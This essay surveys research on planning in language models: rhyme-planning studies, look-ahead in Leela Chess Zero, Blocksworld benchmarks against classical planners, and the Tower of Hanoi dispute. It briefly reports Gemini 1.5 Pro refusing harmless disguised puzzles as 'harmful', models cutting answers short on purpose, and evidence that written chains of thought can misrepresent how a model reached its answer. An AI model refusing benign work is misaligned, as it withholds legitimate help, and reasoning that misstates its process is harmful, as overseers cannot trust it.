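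Nainani and colleagues also compared this model with its base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The base version solved all 11 tasks on which the tuned model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which it planned. On the tetrahedral task, the base version also promoted a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and suppressing the minus-sign feature produced the right one. The researchers think the instruction training mostly helped the model choose between plans. But they selected tasks that the tuned model had already solved, which gave it an advantage.

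Later work on small models supports the improvisation result for poetry. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to recover Anthropic's finding in seven settings with open models and found no plan for the rhyme at the line break. Injecting features there did not change the rhyme in any setting, but injecting the same features as the model wrote the rhyme did. The paper calls the earlier finding "not recovered" in these models, rather than refuted. A plan could take a form that the features don't capture, or appear only in models larger than those tested, which had up to about 2.6 billion parameters.

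### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Influence found at the end of the first line | Do the earlier words prepare for the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for particular words, at the line break | Yes, in the examples shown |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | None in the carrot couplet | No |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | At the last word in all; strong at the line break in two sizes of Gemma | Yes, more often than chance |
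| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Features for the rhyme sound; about 40% redirected in larger models | Little evidence |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | At the last word in most; at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |

Much of the disagreement is about where researchers intervene. The last word of the first line is part of the input, so steering it from "sick" towards "pain" may only change which word the model later uses to choose a rhyme. A model with no plan would then write a line that rhymes with "pain", just as it would if someone had edited the prompt. Last-word steering is therefore weak evidence of forward planning, and it is the only kind of couplet steering that worked in all 23 of Maar and colleagues' models.

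The line break is a better place to look because it has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme must have come from elsewhere. But the model may just have copied it. The five heads in Gemma-3-27B carry information from the last word to the line break, which would be enough to record that the next line should end in "-ight". Claude's features represented specific words, "rabbit" and "habit", which were possible endings for the next line and appeared nowhere in the prompt. Of all the couplet results, this is the closest to choosing an ending in advance.

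A negative result at the line break is not conclusive either. Maar and colleagues suggest that some information travels from the last word of the first line to later words without passing through the line break, which would weaken any intervention there. A model might also spread a plan across several tokens, so that changing any one of them has little effect.

The tests of backward planning differ too. Maar and colleagues remove the first line and test whether the rest of the second line still suggests the rhyme. A model could pass by preparing only the last few words, since "sun and" already suggests "rain". Hanna and Ameisen compare the new line with the old one while still pushing the model towards the new rhyme. That push may be strong enough to hide a small benefit from better wording. Both results could be right if models prepare short phrases near the end of a line but rarely shape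 the whole line around its last word. The phrases Hanna and Ameisen found, such as "in the night", fit this explanation.

On this reading, the evidence from couplets is too weak to conclude that models plan from 1 billion parameters upwards, though the evidence is better for simpler cases such as choosing "a" or "an". The evidence that models plan a whole line comes mainly from Claude, with some support from the two Gemma models. Applying all the tests to the same set of models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods, but nobody has done this.

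### Look-ahead in a chess network

The evidence that a network can look several steps ahead in a single pass is stronger outside language. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. Leela normally combines a neural network with a conventional search through possible moves. The researchers used only the network, a transformer with 15 layers that treats each of the board's 64 squares like a token. It still played at a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess.

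The researchers selected 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. If the network looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though no piece is going there yet.

Jenner and colleagues tested this by patching. They made a small change to each board that altered the stronger network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker one, then copied activations from the changed board into the original run, one square at a time. Copying the square of the third move (counting both players' moves) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square lowered the log odds by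 only 0.55.

One attention head often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting a single attention weight in this head to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, although the network has about 1.5 million such weights. A probe identified the best third move 92% of the time. Here the evidence from decoding and intervention agrees, and the later move influences the earlier one.

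Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network could process information up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play. How far ahead it looked depended strongly on the position. The network may not play the move it finds by looking ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned habits can override the result.

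The chess result shows that a transformer can learn to look ahead without writing anything down, but it is a poor guide to how often a language model does so. Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles that were hard to solve by rules of thumb, and the effects were weaker in puzzles without an immediate recapture on the same square. Looking ahead also helps far more consistently in chess than in text, because a good move nearly always depends on what can follow it, while most words are fairly easy to predict from the words before them.

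### From one word to longer plans

Choosing "an" before "accountant" is planning in a minimal sense, because the model works out its answer one word early and uses it to choose between two articles. A couplet extends the distance to about eight tokens. But thousands of phrases can lead to "rabbit", and if an early word fits badly, the model can usually recover before the end of the line. In the path-star task, by contrast, one wrong node at the start makes the goal unreachable. Success with couplets therefore gives little reason to expect success on problems where every step limits the next.

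Some models can keep track of a more distant ending. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) gave a model instructions such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'." For targets below 11 words, nearly all the sentences had exactly the right length. At 24 words, the typical error was less than four words. The paper attributes this partly to "countdown" heads. But the prompt supplies both the final word and the sentence length, so the model has less to work out than a planner that must choose its own steps. It might start to prepare for "telescope" only when few words remain, much as Qwen-3 does with rhymes.

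It is also unclear how much one kind of planning helps with another. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carried the rhyme contributed little when the same model answered questions. Hanna and Ameisen describe the planning abilities they found as piecemeal. They suggest that a model learns to plan in a particular situation only after it has exhausted easier ways to lower its loss. This is close to Steinhardt's argument, but it implies that models will develop many small planning mechanisms, at least at first. However, the countdown heads serve several tasks, so some parts of these mechanisms may be shared.

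Hanna and Ameisen note that teacher forcing may also discourage planning, because a model that fails to plan for "accountant" is still given the correct "an" during training. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes instead. None of the couplet studies directly measured how this affects planning. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and the open models had at most 70 billion parameters, so newer models may plan further ahead in their activations than these results suggest. But reasoning models have less need to do so, because they can write out a plan and consult it at every later step.

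## Blocksworld: from failing simple planning tasks to matching planning programs

A plan fails if even one of its steps is impossible. Researchers in automated planning have studied planning problems for decades, and they have programs that can check any plan and others, called classical planners, that search for one. They often use Blocksworld as an example, in which a single hand rearranges blocks on a table. Early GPT models failed most Blocksworld tasks with only three to five blocks. By 2026, one language model had solved more tasks than the best classical planner in a comparison across eight kinds of planning problem.

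### A three-block task

A planning task consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is a list of the facts that are currently true, such as "B is on the table". Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. An action a is possible in state s only if pre(a) ⊆ s, and it produces the new state

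s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a).

A plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a state where all the goal facts are true. Each action must be possible in the state where it is taken.

Blocksworld has four actions. The hand can pick up a block from the table, unstack a block from another block, put the block it is holding on the table, or stack it on another block. It can hold only one block, and it can take or cover a block only if nothing is on top of that block. Suppose C is on A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six steps:

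1. Unstack C from A. The hand now holds C, and nothing is on A.
2. Put C on the table. The hand is empty again.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C, which achieves half of the goal.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B, which completes the tower.

The order of the moves matters because the right first move depends on a later one, as it did in the path-star task. A planner could start by stacking B on C, since both are clear, and this would achieve half of the goal. But it would also bury A under the other two blocks, and the planner would have to undo the move to get A out.

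Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements, five in 501 and ten in nearly 59 million. But a Blocksworld task doesn't always require searching through them. Putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up always works, though it often wastes moves. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, but most tests of language models accept any plan that works.

### PlanBench and the disguised blocks

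*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) turned such tasks into a test for language models. Its main Blocksworld set has 600 tasks. The prompt explains the rules in English and gives one solved example. A program then translates the model's answer into formal actions and checks whether they reach the goal. InstructGPT-3, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, solved 6.8% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 34.3%.

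Other parts of the test suggest that search was not the only difficulty. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sequence of possible actions and asked for the resulting state, which only requires keeping track of the blocks, it was right 31.8% of the time. It did better at judging whether a given plan would work, and was right 58.6% of the time.

Blocksworld is an old textbook example, and words such as "stack" and "block" give a model a lot of information about how the puzzle works. PlanBench therefore includes a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but replaces the words. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists one set of replacements: "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb" and "stack" becomes "overcome". An empty hand becomes "harmony", and a block with nothing on it has "province". The prompt still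 includes every precondition and effect, so it contains everything needed to solve the task. Another version replaces the words with random strings.

According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Drew McDermott introduced disguised tasks at a 1998 planning competition to check that the competing programs didn't depend on knowledge of a particular domain. A classical planner treats the original and disguised tasks as identical because it uses only their logical structure. With no solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 ordinary tasks, but only one when they were disguised with misleading words and none when they were disguised with random strings.

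A fall this large means that GPT-4's success depended on familiar words, but it doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 had memorised the solutions. The model might have learned a partial procedure for moving blocks that it could apply only when the text was recognisably about blocks. Misleading words such as "attack" and "feast" also make the tasks harder by pulling a model towards quite different kinds of text. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery tasks, saying that doing so would be harmful. People would probably find the disguised tasks harder too, though a careful person could write down a translation and work from that.

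### Approximate retrieval and external checkers

Kambhampati (2024) argued in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that language models produce results like these because they perform "approximate retrieval". A database returns an exact stored record, but a language model rebuilds a likely answer word by word from patterns in its training text, so it can produce a new answer without any reasoning. He compared this to asking job candidates why manhole covers are round, a question that may once have tested analytical ability but now mostly shows who has studied lists of interview questions.

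Kambhampati also distinguished knowledge about planning from the ability to turn it into a plan that works. A model can give sensible advice about organising a wedding, and nobody notices if two steps conflict, because nobody follows the text exactly. In Blocksworld, a conflict between steps makes the plan fail. He thought many papers reporting planning ability had tested only the knowledge, or had let a person repair the conflicts through repeated hints. A person who knows the answer can unintentionally steer a model towards it, as Clever Hans's trainer did when he gave the horse cues.

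In two studies from his group, models asked to check their own work rejected good answers and accepted bad ones, and their performance got worse. He therefore proposed LLM-Modulo, which pairs a language model with an external checker. The model suggests a plan, a conventional program tests it, and any errors go back to the model for another attempt. The system only outputs plans that pass the test, so its answers are correct as long as the formal description of the task is correct, but the model may never find a correct plan. In earlier tests by his group, the combination solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld tasks.

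The proposal is useful whether or not the retrieval thesis is true. The thesis is hard to test, partly because Kambhampati discounts some kinds of success in advance. If training a model on more planning problems improved its scores, he would say that the training had converted planning into retrieval. That description would fit both a model that had stored thousands of solutions and one that had learned a procedure it could apply to any new task. The transformers that learned to search small graphs show that training can teach a model such a procedure. The disguised tasks are a better test, because if the thesis is true, scores should fall when the words become unfamiliar.

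### From Llama to o1

By September 2024, many companies had released larger and better-trained models, and Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, ran them on the same tasks. "LRM" stands for large reasoning model. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, added DeepSeek-R1. The scores below are for prompts without a solved example:

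| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 42.6% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

Among models without reasoning training, Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, had the highest score on the ordinary tasks. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters scored 34%. As chat models became larger and better trained, they improved a great deal on the ordinary tasks but hardly at all on the disguised ones, as the retrieval thesis would predict. Only the reasoning models scored much higher on the disguised tasks.

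The tasks had been public since 2022, so o1-preview might have seen the disguised words in training. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore created a new disguise from random strings. The model still solved 37.3% of the tasks, whereas earlier models had solved essentially none. They conceded at the time that o1 was a move from approximate retrieval towards "approximate reasoning".

But o1-preview did badly on longer problems. It solved only 23.6% of 110 ordinary tasks that had six to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28. Its developers seemed to have capped the length of its reasoning, which may have lowered the score. It also often failed to recognize impossible tasks. Of 100 ordinary tasks with no solution, it correctly identified 27 as impossible, gave an empty plan for 19 and produced a full plan for the other 54. When the tasks used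 random strings, it called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 tasks in an average of 0.265 seconds each on a personal computer. On the ordinary tasks, o1-preview took about 40 seconds each and cost $42 per 100. DeepSeek-R1 later scored within a percentage point of o1-preview on these tasks for about $2 per 100, but planners were still far cheaper and more reliable.

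### 360 new tasks

These small tasks could no longer separate the best models from a planner. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they revised in 2026 to include newer models. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all. The Blocksworld tasks had 5 to 477 blocks.

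The domains vary widely. In Childsnack, the planner makes and serves sandwiches to children, some of whom have allergies. In Floortile, robots paint a pattern on a floor, with restrictions on how they can move. In Miconic, a lift takes passengers to their floors, and in Rovers, the planner coordinates vehicles that collect samples on another planet. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them. In Spanner, the planner collects tools and tightens nuts, and in Transport, it delivers packages.

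Each model received a formal description of the domain and the task, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. The validation program VAL checked every plan. The researchers ran three classical planners on the same tasks, giving each planner 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. The best of them, Scorpion Maidu, had won one of the competition's tracks.

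Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, solved 245 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 234. DecStar, another competition winner, solved 227. LAMA, the planner that earlier studies had mostly used for comparison, solved 204, and GPT-5 solved 205. Of the older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

To test how much the models relied on words, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the tasks with a random string:

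| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
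| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

On the disguised tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by 5.7%, GPT-5's by 26% and DeepSeek-R1's by 41%, from 157 tasks to 93. GPT-4.1 could no longer solve any. Familiar words still help, but they make little difference to the best model's score. Its chains of thought were much longer without them, however, and sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens.

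The large improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 partly reflects strict scoring, which Schaeffer and colleagues also used to explain sudden jumps in performance. A plan fails if any step is wrong, so if errors are independent, raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of completing a 200-step plan from 13% to 82%.

### Does recognising the puzzle explain the scores?

Because the tasks were new, the models could not have memorised their solutions. But they might have recognised a disguised domain and used what they had learned about it in training. Corrêa and colleagues checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning text for signs of this. The model consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

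Disguising the tasks lowered the model's total by seven both in the four domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it didn't (from 141 to 134). If recognition explained the high disguised scores, one would expect the model to do much worse in the domains it didn't recognise. The equal drops are therefore good evidence against the simplest form of the memorisation argument, in which the model removes the disguise and recites a familiar solution.

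This evidence isn't conclusive, though. The two groups of domains differ in other ways, and GPT-5's results suggest that these differences matter. GPT-5 lost 41% of its score in the four domains that Gemini recognised and only 17% in the others. Perhaps those four are harder to solve without meaningful names, in which case recognition may have protected Gemini from a larger fall. A model could also use a familiar pattern without naming it in its reasoning text. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, does not publish its models' raw chains of thought, so the researchers may have read an edited version of Gemini's reasoning.

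Differences of several tasks may also be due to chance, since each model had only one attempt. Gemini 3 Pro, the previous version, solved four more Blocksworld tasks with the disguise than without it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more in Spanner, though random strings are very unlikely to make a task easier. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu may also be due to chance.

The disguise can't rule out a subtler form of memorisation, in which the models learned general recipes for solving these tasks. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the standard recipe of putting all the blocks on the table and then building the towers from scratch. Applying it to a large new task requires keeping accurate track of many steps, but no search. The language models also did best in Childsnack and Spanner, where the same few actions repeat. A model that had learned good recipes and could follow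 them reliably would produce this pattern of scores. Following recipes still counts as reasoning under the broad definition, since the tasks were new and longer than most textbook examples, but not for Nwadike and colleagues, who reserve the word for search.

### Where the planners still win

All three planners solved every Miconic task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed nine. In Rovers, LAMA solved 34 tasks and Gemini solved 16. In Sokoban, Scorpion Maidu solved 22 and Gemini solved 15. Sokoban is probably the best test of looking ahead among the eight domains, because one careless push can trap a box in a corner permanently and no simple method works on every map.

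The models' advantage also depends on which planners they are compared with. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would solve 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini. That choice benefits from hindsight, but it shows that the planners' strengths differ as much as the models' do.

A planner runs on a single processor core and typically finds its solutions within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-chip memory. Corrêa and colleagues report that language models use orders of magnitude more energy than planners, even when they solve as many tasks. Language models also can't guarantee a correct plan. A validator can easily catch a wrong one, but if a model finds no plan, nobody can tell from that whether one exists. Many planners are built to find a plan whenever there is one, given enough time and memory. The study did not require the shortest plans,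 and planners still have a decisive advantage at finding those.

### Counting squares in SokoBench

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same year, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. It reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between, so the solution is the same move repeated. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, on corridors from five to 100 squares long in four orientations. Accuracy dropped steadily once a solution needed more than about 25 moves, which the researchers took as a sign of a fundamental limit on planning ahead.

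The corridors seem to test counting more than planning. The model has to count a row of identical characters and then write the right number of moves, with no choices to make along the way. Monti and colleagues blame miscounting for most of the errors. An error becomes more likely as the corridor gets longer, so a model with a 3% chance of going wrong at each square would get 47% of 25-square corridors right but only 5% of 100-square ones.

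They also gave GPT-5-mini a classical planner, so the model only had to describe the corridor in formal language. This should have removed any difficulty with planning itself, but scores improved only slightly. The model's descriptions were nearly always valid, but they often gave the corridor the wrong length. An external checker or solver, which Kambhampati recommends, therefore still depends on the model to describe the problem accurately.

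A general limit of 25 moves is hard to reconcile with the longer plans in the other study. Several models there produced valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 solved one Miconic task in 1,729 steps. Those tasks name every object and location, so a model doesn't have to count characters. The models in SokoBench were also weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro and could write at most 32,768 tokens per answer. Some wrong answers came from models that repeated the same reasoning until they hit that cap, which is a real failure to keep track of what they had already tried. Monti and colleagues acknowledge that results from corridors may not apply to richer problems.

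They cite earlier work in which o1-preview solved about 10% to 12% of proper Sokoban puzzles alone and about 43% in an LLM-Modulo system. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 (33%), a higher rate than o1-preview alone, but on different puzzles, so the results can't be compared directly.

### What the sceptics say about reasoning models

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that reasoning models are much better at planning problems, but they don't attribute much of the improvement to reasoning. In their view, reinforcement learning gradually "compiles" the answer-checking program's verdicts into the model, which then retrieves good answers more often. They see reasoning models as better generators of guesses and still recommend an external checker.

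They also deny that a chain of thought is a record of reasoning. They examined small models that other researchers had trained on the steps of conventional search programs. Many of the steps these models wrote broke the rules of the search, including some that led to correct answers. Kambhampati's laboratory later replaced the correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall, according to Quanta Magazine. This is good evidence that readable steps can mislead people about how a model found its answer. It is weaker evidence about whether the model can plan, because a network might plan in its activations even when the steps it writes are nonsense.

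In the same article, from July 2026, Kambhampati still favours approximate retrieval as the explanation, and now places it between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He suggests that the words in a chain of thought may work like mumbling to jog one's memory. He thinks the models usually aren't learning the algorithm behind a task, and that their training limits how many steps they can manage, though newer models can manage more. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees and says that the models reason as people do. Both have a position to defend, and OpenAI keeps the raw chains of thought private, so outsiders can't easily check Bubeck's claim.

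Kambhampati's retrieval account has become harder to distinguish from the view that models learn partial procedures. If models produce valid plans for large new tasks with meaningless names by retrieval, they must also combine what they retrieve so that every precondition holds. In his 2024 essay, Kambhampati wrote that language models lacked this ability to assemble a plan.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) provides some evidence that a model can adapt internally to unfamiliar words. As QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, worked on disguised Blocksworld tasks, its internal representations adapted, and interventions on them had measurable effects. But the study covers only one model and one domain, and a control with shuffled data also produced unexpected gains in some later layers.

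### Tests of newer models

*Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) searched for replacement names that would confuse models, and found some that still sharply reduced the success of several reasoning models, especially on Blocksworld. Some of the loss was easy to reverse. On another task, OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 60% to 98% when the researchers asked it to translate the names back into sensible ones first. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues had given GPT-4 a ready-made translation of Mystery Blocksworld, and it scored only 10%, well below its score on ordinary Blocksworld. o4-mini could combine translating with planning, but it didn't do so often enough without being asked.

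*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with two classical planners on 48 Blocksworld tasks. GPT-5.2 solved all 48, taking about 102 seconds each. With a limit of 300 seconds, OPTIC solved 22 and Fast Downward 13. The researchers deliberately picked tasks that would strain the planners, so the result is weak evidence about which method is better in general. But GPT-5.2 did solve tasks that were too large for two well-known planners to finish within the limit, about a year and a half after o1-preview had failed most problems of 20 steps or more.

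Models can also plan by writing a program that solves every task in a domain. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote such programs for 13 domains. Ten passed a set of debugging tasks on the first attempt, and the other three passed after one correction. The model also wrote a proof about each program, which addresses the lack of guarantees, although the proofs in six domains needed a more elaborate, iterative procedure. A finished program can run on an ordinary computer, so it also avoids most of the cost. Kambhampati doubts that models learn the algorithm behind a task, but in this case a model wrote the algorithm itself. However, the model may have drawn on published solutions to well-known domains, and writing a correct procedure is easier in one respect than following it by hand, because the computer keeps track of every step.

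## Long sequences of steps: the Tower of Hanoi dispute and METR's time horizon

A model can have the right procedure and still lose its place while following it. The Tower of Hanoi is a good test of this, because its solution is short to describe and long to carry out. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, one moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk across, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

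M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves to solve with three disks, 1,023 with ten and 32,767 with 15. In June 2025 a team at Apple reported that leading reasoning models solved small versions of the puzzle and failed completely on somewhat larger ones. Researchers have since argued about whether the models failed to reason or just made a mistake somewhere in a long list of moves.

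### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap ends of a row with one empty space, and no checker may move backwards. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle was a version of Blocksworld. The researchers could enlarge each puzzle without changing its rules, and a simulator checked every move.

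"The Illusion of Thinking" compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. It also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. On the smallest puzzles, the models that answered directly did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest ones, both kinds scored zero.

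In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near that point they also wrote less before answering, although they were well below their length limit. The amount they wrote dropped most in OpenAI's o3-mini. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the solution early in its reasoning and then kept exploring wrong ones. On harder puzzles it found the solution late, and on the hardest it never found it, often because it stuck to an early wrong attempt.

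Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it, in both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The researchers concluded that the models have trouble following logical steps as well as finding them.

Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the Apple paper "pretty devastating to LLMs" in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, but he also saw a weakness in its argument. Willison (2025) was less impressed. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he compared the Apple paper to the many trick questions that had already exposed failings in the models.

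### Output limits, impossible crossings and a joke

At about ten tokens per move, the 15-disk solution takes some 330,000 tokens, five times as many as the models could write. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised this objection and several others. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat for three, but the scoring program still counted them as failures. Models also sometimes ended an answer early on purpose, stating that this was to keep it from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, several models nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran few trials.

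The comment spread widely as a refutation of Apple's paper, but Lawsen had meant it as a joke. Claude Opus did most of the writing, and Lawsen later said the comment was full of errors, according to The Decoder. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying he intended "obvious satire" and then learned that reviewers regularly see serious submissions of about the same quality. One error was an early version's assumption that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would have used up the output limit at about seven disks, almost exactly where the models failed. In the corrected version, the limit allows about 12 disks.

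Some of the objections were sound anyway, and Apple's team later dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Their main results still held, because the models had mostly failed at much smaller sizes. Models usually failed even the three-pair River Crossing puzzle, which needs only 11 crossings. In the Tower of Hanoi, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. A model that had only run out of room for its answer would have made correct moves until it stopped.

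Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, defended the shrinking reasoning text in comments quoted by The Decoder. He says the models show good judgment when they recognise their limits and look for an alternative to thousands of error-prone steps. He also asks why anyone should judge a language model without a code interpreter, since most chatbots have one. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the standard program for the Tower of Hanoi is probably in the training data, so a model that writes it may only be recalling it. A correct program is good evidence that the model has the method available, but not that it could have worked the method out.

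Lawsen also noticed that Apple's Blocksworld prompt asked for the fewest possible moves, which makes the puzzle much harder, although the simulator accepted any valid solution. Much of the models' reasoning may have gone toward a requirement that didn't affect their scores.

### Smaller steps, the same failure

If long answers were the problem, models should do better when they only have to write a few moves at a time. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a fixed number of moves, then started a new prompt from the position the model had reached. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Its reasoning text for each request also got shorter on puzzles that were too hard for it, even though each answer was short. This counts against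 Chan's explanation, at least as a complete explanation.

The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns. The pair did worse and began to struggle with only four disks. They usually kept making legal moves, but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal. This looks like a failure to work out which move to make next, rather than a slip in copying out a known solution.

The replication got the opposite result on River Crossing. Given only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings but no search. With five pairs and a boat for three, few sequences of crossings work and it is easy to choose wrongly.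 The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much planning a puzzle requires.

### What a small error rate does to a long answer

Errors compound over a list of moves just as they do in exact-match scoring, so a model with accuracy p per move completes m moves with probability pᵐ if errors are independent. For the shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi, this gives:

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
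|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the whole puzzle 77% of the time with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. On a graph of success against the number of disks, this looks like a collapse, even though the model works the same way throughout.

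Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, expect performance to decline gradually as puzzles grow if a model is using genuine algorithmic reasoning, and to collapse suddenly if it is matching patterns. But they also give the formula above for the Tower of Hanoi and note that it leads to a sharp collapse, so a sudden collapse doesn't show which of the two a model is doing. Every model they tested except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed on the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, including GPT-5 Pro, which did best across all their puzzles. However, they count an incomplete answer as a collapse, so the collapses again include both models that lost track and models that stopped early.

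A constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results very well either. If the first mistake tends to come around move 40, the model is getting roughly 2% of its moves wrong. At that rate, it should solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. The models seem to be less accurate on larger puzzles even in their early moves, before the length of the answer has had much effect.

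Random choice of tokens isn't the main cause of these failures. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always write its most probable token, it failed every attempt at eight disks, though it had succeeded in 18% of attempts with normal sampling.
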